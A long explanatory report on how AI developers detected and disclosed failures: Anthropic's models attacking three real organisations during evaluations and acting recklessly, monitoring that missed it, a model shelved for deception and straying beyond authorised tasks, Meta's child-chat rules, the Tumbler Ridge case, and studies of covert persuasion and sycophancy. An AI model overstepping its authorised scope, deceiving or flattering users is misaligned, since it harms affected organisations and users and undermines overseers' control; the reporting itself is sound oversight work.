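OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search and stopped its hacking exercises on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It began notifying the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The models entered the systems of three real organisations, and in one incident they gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

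The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admitted that its expanded monitoring of agents had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk exercises live, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards.

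In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew that explanation and said it now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements. In July Anthropic had also found it somewhat reassuring that the newest model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. When Anthropic reran that episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

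Anthropic's July search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found it in August only because they were collecting records for METR to inspect. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found nothing else as serious. Its agreement with METR gives the investigators eight weeks, which both sides can extend, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. These terms are considerably broader than those OpenAI gave its reviewers.

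Both companies have at least begun to apply the remedies they announced. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and restarted one large training run on 28 August under new security requirements. Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person, and it asked outside testers with access to less restricted models to commit to new safety practices. So far, most of the evidence that these measures work comes from the companies' own tests.

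Companies' confidence in their own safeguards is also weak evidence that they work. In mid-August, when OpenAI paused some model work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and retracted its account of the first three.

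### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

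Internal oversight worked in this case. OpenAI tested the model against its standard, found that it fell short, and held it back before public release. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI has kept its May 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. An earlier sign came with the release of GPT-6 Astra, when OpenAI described a new alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. Neither case shows whether OpenAI would now block a model that merely flatters people.

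Caution was easier for OpenAI because another embarrassing failure would have been so damaging at the time. The Hugging Face breach had happened two months earlier, state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents, and it was preparing for an expected sale of shares to the public. A clearer test of its oversight would be a small update released under less scrutiny, with a rival about to launch and only a few testers objecting.

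Outsiders can also learn less from a success like this than from a failure, because OpenAI had no damage to explain and little is public about how close the decision was or who argued against it. Companies may stop other faulty releases without anyone outside hearing about it, so the public record probably makes internal oversight look worse than it is.

### Comparing the accounts

The table shows how long each company took to recognise its problem and to tell the public, and what it left out of its first account.

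| Incident | Kind of failure | Time to recognise it | Time to disclose it | Missing from the first account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | No test for flattery; vague warning overruled | About 2 days after full release | Within days; full account a week after release | Testers' doubts |
| Grok, May 2025 | Review bypassed | Not stated | About 1 day after the change | Who made the change, and its wording |
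| Grok, July 2025 | Unclear; perhaps a poor review | By the next morning | 4 days after the update | Who approved the update |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Warnings not escalated | 12 days after agents regained internet access; 8 weeks after the first sighting | 1 day after recognition; full account 5 weeks later | Warnings in May and June |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Not detected | About 3 months for the April cases, 7 for the January case | 6 days after recognition for the first three | The fourth incident; the models' recklessness |

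The companies recognised problems quickly when they happened in front of users. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT was fawning, and anyone on X could read Grok's posts. The companies took weeks or months to recognise problems in their tests, which nobody outside was watching. Many of the harms a chatbot can do in private conversation are similarly hard for outsiders to see, because each user sees only their own conversation and may not recognise the harm.

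In most of these cases, the company told the public within about a week of learning that something was wrong. But the sample is biased. Users had already seen the faults in ChatGPT and Grok, and Hugging Face had already published its own account of the attack, so the models' developers would have gained little by staying silent. Anthropic is a partial exception, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing. But it still had to warn them, so the news might have come out anyway, and a rival had just disclosed something worse. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed break-ins by its models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Incidents that no outsider could have discovered may be missing from the record.

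The early accounts were also too favorable to the companies. OpenAI's second report on flattery added the testers' doubts, its August report on Hugging Face added the missed alerts, and Anthropic's September report added an incident and a more critical assessment of its models. The companies may not have been hiding anything, since a thorough investigation takes time and Anthropic says it had wanted to disclose quickly. But xAI gave no comparable second account of its May incident, so its first account can't be checked against a fuller one.

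These reports explain systems better than they show who was responsible. Anthropic wrote that it followed a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering custom of looking for faults in the process rather than in individuals so that staff will speak freely. None of the companies named the person who approved a bad change or decided that a warning could wait. Leaving out names may well help a company learn, but it leaves users, courts and shareholders unable to tell whether the same person is still making those decisions.

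A candid company can also look worse than a silent one. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by reviewing its own records, and the fourth while collecting more records for METR. If it had not looked, it might have had none to report. OpenAI volunteered the most damaging fact about the flattery incident, that testers had sensed a problem before launch. xAI's short statement in May gave critics much less material.

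Even outside investigators have to consider how companies will react to their reports. Wijk and colleagues wrote that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting researchers in after the next serious incident. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledged that this concern affected some of their judgements in drafting, editing and agreeing what to leave out.

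## What leaked documents and insiders reveal

AI companies choose what to include in their own post-mortems. Leaks, lawsuits and former insiders have revealed things the companies would probably have kept private. This material is also selected, often by people with a grievance or a court case to win, so how far it can be trusted depends heavily on whether the company has confirmed it.

### Meta's written rules

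Meta runs chatbots inside Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. An internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" set out acceptable answers for the people who built and trained the chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) made parts of it public. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document ran to 200 pages and had a section on users who describe themselves as children, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. One answer the rules classed as acceptable called a child's body "a work of art". Other passages let the chatbots produce false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

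The rules did forbid describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Under the rules, an acceptable answer was not necessarily a desirable one. They set the limit of what Meta would tolerate, but they don't show how often its chatbots gave children such answers.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the Reuters investigation, reported that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. Meta responded that the passages on children did not comply with its broader policies, and it removed the ones that permitted flirting and romantic roleplay. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the approvals, because legal and policy reviewers should notice when a rule contradicts company policy.

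Meta's own standards allowed a chatbot to flirt with a 13-year-old, so nobody had to bypass a check for it to happen. The remedy is to write a good rule, as it is when none exists. But this case was worse in one respect, because a tester who found such a conversation could have looked up the standard and recorded a pass. An auditor who checked only whether Meta followed its own standards would have passed it too.

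Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content differs from producing it. Meta had spent years writing rules about what its users could post, which may explain why its staff asked what they could tolerate from a chatbot instead of what the company was willing to say to a child.

Meta's approval process had not led to the change. The company made it after questions from Reuters raised the prospect of publicity. In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward Markey's office treated the timing as evidence that the company has no regard for child safety. The document doesn't fully support that conclusion, since it also banned worse conduct, but Markey had some reason for impatience because he had already written to Meta's chief executive about its chatbots in September 2023. Meta later announced new rules for teenagers, including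 training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with them.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local school before shooting herself. Later that month, the public learned that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the attack and had not told the police.

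OpenAI has confirmed the outline of events. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account for scenarios involving gun violence, and the case went to human reviewers. Some staff debated whether to notify the police, but company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, according to Mother Jones (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, the force confirmed (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

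She also opened a second account after OpenAI banned her. The company's system for recognising banned users who return failed to detect her, and OpenAI found the new account only after her name became public. Its vice president of global policy admitted this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026).

The chats are less firmly established, because what the public has seen of them comes from people suing OpenAI. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes fuller versions of the families' complaints, which a court released on 8 December 2026. In spring 2025, before the ban, the attacker allegedly told ChatGPT that she enjoyed thinking about a mass-casualty attack. ChatGPT replied that violent thoughts without intention to act were more common than people realised. In another exchange, she asked what would stop her from attacking a shopping mall, and it allegedly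 answered, "I'm not calling the cops."

About six months before the shooting, which would have been around August 2025, she asked whether people would idolise her after a shooting. This was after the ban, so she presumably used the account that OpenAI had not noticed. The reviewers in June could not have seen the question, which matters when judging their decision.

OpenAI replied to the lawsuits on 7 December. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and said ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both sides' descriptions could be accurate, since a chatbot can refuse very often and still give a few terrible answers. The number of refusals is also awkward for OpenAI, because a monitoring system ought to find a user who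 provokes that many.

### Who decided not to call

The biggest dispute is over how OpenAI made its decision in June 2025. Thirty people who were at the school sued in September 2026, and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their claims. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but were overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it at first hand.

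Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral, which is the more important half of the allegation.

If OpenAI's account is right, staff applied a threshold that turned out to be too narrow, and the remedy is to rewrite it. If the plaintiffs are right, trained staff gave a correct warning and somebody with other priorities overruled it. A better threshold would not stop that person from overruling the next warning. OpenAI holds the emails and case notes from June 2025, which would probably show which account is right.

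Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond on the record that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from the product. He worked there the year before the decision, so his account is useful for understanding how the system was built but not what happened in this case.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI has rewritten its criteria for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary explained that the new criteria allow for the fact that a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated filters' thresholds. Two days earlier, ministers had complained that OpenAI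 brought "no substantial new safety measures" to a meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so that work began before the attack. If the company had reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old criteria, it might have caught this one in time, but O'Leary did not mention any such review. NPR (2026) reported that in April OpenAI still publicly described its policy in terms of imminent and credible risk, so the change lies mostly in how staff interpret those words, which outsiders cannot easily check.

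Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police. In June, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more, and in September its attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked for a change to the Criminal Code, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported.

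The province also sued OpenAI in California that month. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes the province's claim that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy. That is possible, but nobody can know whether the police would have acted on a call eight months before the attack, or whether their action would have prevented it.

Sharma said OpenAI refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June when the company had not complied, and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI then challenged the order in court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

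In the California case, OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep the chats sealed. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected that argument and pointed out that the province opposed sealing. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as for advice on making explosives. One of her reasons was that the press had already published many of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). *Mother Jones* had done so in September and November. Its September article did not describe its sources, as The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted, so readers could not judge it at the time. But the article helped to get the chats unsealed, and readers can now compare it with the released conversations.

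### Objections to a duty to alert the police

After the shooting, many Canadians asked why the law did not require OpenAI to call the police. Each AI company sets its own policy on when to do so. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could legislate but says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

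The arithmetic supports her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or 900 people, is planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would produce 810 correct flags and about 900,000 mistaken ones. Even if human reviewers then kept every correct flag and threw out 99% of the mistakes, the police would still receive about 9,000 reports on harmless people, and only about one report in twelve would be right. Some of the harmless people would be novelists, and others would be in distress and poorly able to cope with a police visit.

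Privacy is the other main objection. People tell chatbots things they would not post on social media, and The Logic, a Canadian business publication, describes ministers as weighing the privacy of those conversations against preventing violence. If users think the police may read their confessions of violent thoughts, some will stop confiding in chatbots, including people a chatbot might have steered towards help. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, discusses the trade-off in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026).

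One proposed compromise is a triage agency that would receive companies' reports and decide which ones the police should see. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* grants that this could reduce overreporting and clarify who is accountable. But the agency would still depend on companies constantly scanning private conversations, and it would judge fragments of text without knowing the person's circumstances. American law has a similar arrangement for images of child sexual abuse, which are much easier to judge than a person's intentions. Companies must report any such images they find to a national clearinghouse, but they don't have to search for them.

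These objections are weaker against a duty that begins once a company's own reviewers have banned someone over violence, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, than against a duty to report whatever a filter flags. OpenAI had already scanned the chats and a person had read them, so a report would have required no new surveillance. Even the narrower duty could backfire, because it gives a company a reason to employ fewer reviewers, or to refer every doubtful case and let the police take the blame.

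A regulator could also review these decisions without taking them over. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* complains that no Canadian regulator had the power to scrutinise OpenAI's choice. If companies had to record each close case and show the record to a regulator on request, the regulator could notice when the threshold for reporting to police was too high, without companies having to send police thousands of extra reports.

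### What OpenAI's board did not know in 2023

Even a company's own directors may lack information. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, said in a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. According to Bloomberg, she also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* mentions that she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, had criticised OpenAI's governance in the *Economist* two days before the podcast.

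Three of the board's members in 2022 were OpenAI executives, so "the board" here presumably means the outside directors. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular, so not telling the directors about it looks worse now than it would have at the time.

The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. She also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that McCauley heard of this from an employee in a corridor.

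In a reply that Slashdot reproduced, Bret Taylor, who chaired the board after the crisis, said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to an independent review, which had concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. This does not really answer Toner, because directors can be badly informed about safety whatever their reasons for firing the chief executive.

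Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified under oath in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He confirmed that before Altman's dismissal he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also acknowledged that much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. The testimony establishes what Sutskever told the directors, but it is much weaker evidence that the accusations were true.

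OpenAI has since changed its structure and replaced that board. The case remains relevant because the directors formally had the power to dismiss the chief executive but, by Toner's account, relied on him for much of what they knew.

### How insiders can speak

For years OpenAI made it expensive for former staff to criticise the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. OpenAI dropped the clause and released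 most former employees from their promises. It does not dispute that the clause existed, so former employees' silence before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had no complaints.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The concern must be either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass on what it produces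 to their directors every quarter, which could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023.

The law would have helped less in the other cases. It does not protect staff who talk to journalists, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover rules that let a chatbot flirt with children. It probably would not have protected an OpenAI investigator who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge decision to the authorities either, because the feared attack was too small. California's general whistleblower law protects staff who report suspected law-breaking, but if OpenAI is right that it had no duty to warn the police, there was no law-breaking to report.

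The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill some of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. That version would protect employees and contractors who report any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from using employment agreements to waive these rights.

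Staff can also talk to outside assessors the company has invited. OpenAI began embedded assessments in November 2026, and the protocols for them include a section on discussions with employees. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets staff share confidential information. This is safer for an employee than leaking, but the company chooses the assessors.

### Which failures come out

The public sees only part of the evidence, usually the most shocking part. Reuters quoted the worst lines from 200 pages of Meta's standards, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the worst of the Tumbler Ridge chats. Toner said she could not share all her examples. More also comes out about some companies than others. By September 2026, NPR had counted more than 30 lawsuits over harm to chatbot users, Bond reports, and most involved ChatGPT, which has the most users. A rival with fewer users and fewer disgruntled former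 staff may have fewer known failures even if its oversight is no better.

The December rulings and filings in the Tumbler Ridge cases also do not prove that Lehane, or anyone else in public relations, had a say in the decision not to call the police. When Corley unsealed the chats, she made no finding about who overruled whom. OpenAI has asked for the suits to be dismissed, and in deciding such a request, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then give them a case. A win for the families at this stage would therefore not prove those claims.

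## What experiments and usage data show about harm to users

A lawsuit or leaked document can show how badly one conversation went, but it is a poor guide to the harm a chatbot does across hundreds of millions of users. Researchers can measure small effects on many people well by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and comparing the results. To measure rare and severe harms, they need to count signs of trouble in real conversations, which the company usually holds.

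### A secretly slanted system prompt

When Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, anyone could see that something was wrong. A company, or one employee with access to the system prompt, could be less obvious by telling the chatbot to nudge users only when a political subject came up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested almost exactly this.

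Researchers built an app similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups for eight more weeks. For one group, the system prompt instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the topic naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

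Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a referendum, hidden argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The uncertainty range for the 1-point shift is -1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could be zero.

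The hidden instruction had little effect, mainly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app, but 40% still never saw one. The mentions were usually short asides in conversations about something else. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income received more than twice as many of these asides, but their views shifted no more than other people's.

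A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made participants rate the app as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. But perceived bias rose by only about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, a difference that is measurable across many people but hard for any one user to spot. Participants also used the app about as much as before. A company therefore couldn't rely on complaints or falling use to reveal a slanted prompt. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect one by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for changes.

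A small effect could still decide a close vote. If 100 million voters used a chatbot that pushed one side of a question, and half already agreed with that side, a 1-point shift among the rest would change 500,000 minds. However, the researchers expect weaker effects on issues where people have firmer opinions. They also cite Anthropic's finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting.

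The result is less reassuring for subjects that users raise themselves. In an earlier test on the same app, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and gave some of them a chatbot with hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A prompt that slanted answers about a medicine, or about the company's rivals, would also reach people who had asked about those subjects. A company could also slant a model through further training, which the researchers did not test. However, the participants knew they were in a study, which may have put them on guard.

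### What a persuasive conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI is once someone has agreed to talk. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. In the first two of the four experiments, AI shifted their ratings about 14 points more than an unrelated chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by about 8 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

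AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A product team that lengthens a chatbot's answers may therefore make it more persuasive without intending to.

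False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones. Participants were also about as likely to feel that their conversation partner had made things up whether few or many of its claims were false. A company therefore can't count on users to report a chatbot that is misleading them.

AI also led people to donate more money. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

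The two sets of results are compatible, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a long conversation that people were paid to have, while Velez and colleagues found that such conversations seldom happen by accident. Persuasiveness also varies by model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive. The same slanted prompt could therefore have a larger effect in one company's product than in another's.

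### Flattery

OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025, so nobody outside the company could study what it did to users. Researchers have since built their own flattering chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first checked how common the problem was by giving 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

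In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with one of two versions of a chatbot. One version was about as flattering as leading commercial models. Its users rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things, than users of the other version did. In two experiments with imagined quarrels, the effects were larger, and telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference. The researchers measured intentions right after one conversation, so they don't know who later apologised. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes further experiments in which flattering chatbots made political attitudes more extreme.

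Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Compared with the neutral version, the flattering one made people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). It also narrowed the gap between how inclined they were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot.

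The flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt about as well understood by them, and showed no less intellectual humility. The drop in satisfaction was not one of the study's main outcomes, and the study used topics where flattery was especially likely to do harm, such as a plan to end a friendship. The experiment is decent evidence of a small effect but weak evidence that flattery makes people withdraw from their friends.

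Small average effects can still push many people past a threshold. Suppose 10 million people use a flattering chatbot as often as these participants did, and their satisfaction follows a bell curve. The drop in satisfaction was about 0.2 standard deviations. If everyone moved down by that much, the share below the level that previously marked off the least satisfied 5% would rise to 7.4%, adding 240,000 people, hardly any of whom would think of complaining about a chatbot.

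Users might even prefer flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants trusted flattering models more. OpenAI's trial users had likewise liked its flattering update.

### Loneliness and dependence

Surveys often find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of topic. People who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent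 on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it and no group went without a chatbot, so the study could not fully establish whether heavier use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the study as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

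In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one, and blocked the main services in participants' browsers. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations and increased how often people met others in person. Some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The researchers found no significant change in mood or wider well-being.

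This is better evidence that chatbot use causes some loneliness, even among people who mostly use it for work, but it is still not strong. Participants knew which group they were in, and about 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the other group. The result also does not fit well with the finding about heavy users. If long hours caused the loneliness, the people who had spent the most time on AI each day should have benefited most from stopping, but they did not. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more.

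Other experiments suggest that companion chatbots can help users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review of research on these chatbots, describes experiments in which talking to one temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study it describes, daily texting with a randomly chosen person worked better than texting with a chatbot. A chatbot could comfort someone for an evening and still, over months, replace some of the conversations that would have kept them less lonely, but none of these studies ran long enough to test this.

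A chatbot's warmth also affects attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of a model ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet users of the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. The researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health.

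If a company tested a warmer chatbot for only a few days, the trial would overstate how much people would like the change later and would end before most of their attachment had formed.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

These experiments cannot measure the worst harms, because suicidal crises are rare and no ethical researcher would deliberately give a suicidal person a chatbot that handled the subject badly. The main public evidence on how often such crises appear in real use comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people.

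| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number, if 800 million users | Test score, August 2025 GPT-5 | Test score, October 2025 GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the numbers cannot be added together. If the October rates still held among the 900 million weekly users ChatGPT had by February 2026, about 1.35 million people would show signs of suicidal planning each week. But OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

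The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In any group of 800 million people, many would be suicidal or psychotic in a given week even if chatbots had never existed. Some of them will tell a chatbot about it, perhaps because it is available at any hour. Showing that ChatGPT was the cause would require comparing these users with similar people who used a different version or none. The figure for emotional attachment is a partial exception, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but it is unclear whether the attachment replaced human company or filled an existing gap.

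The counts are uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that they include some false positives, and if its detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The detector will also miss people who never state their intentions plainly. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the same people are counted each week, so the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are always the same people, to about 62 million, if they are new every week.

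### How well ChatGPT answers people in crisis

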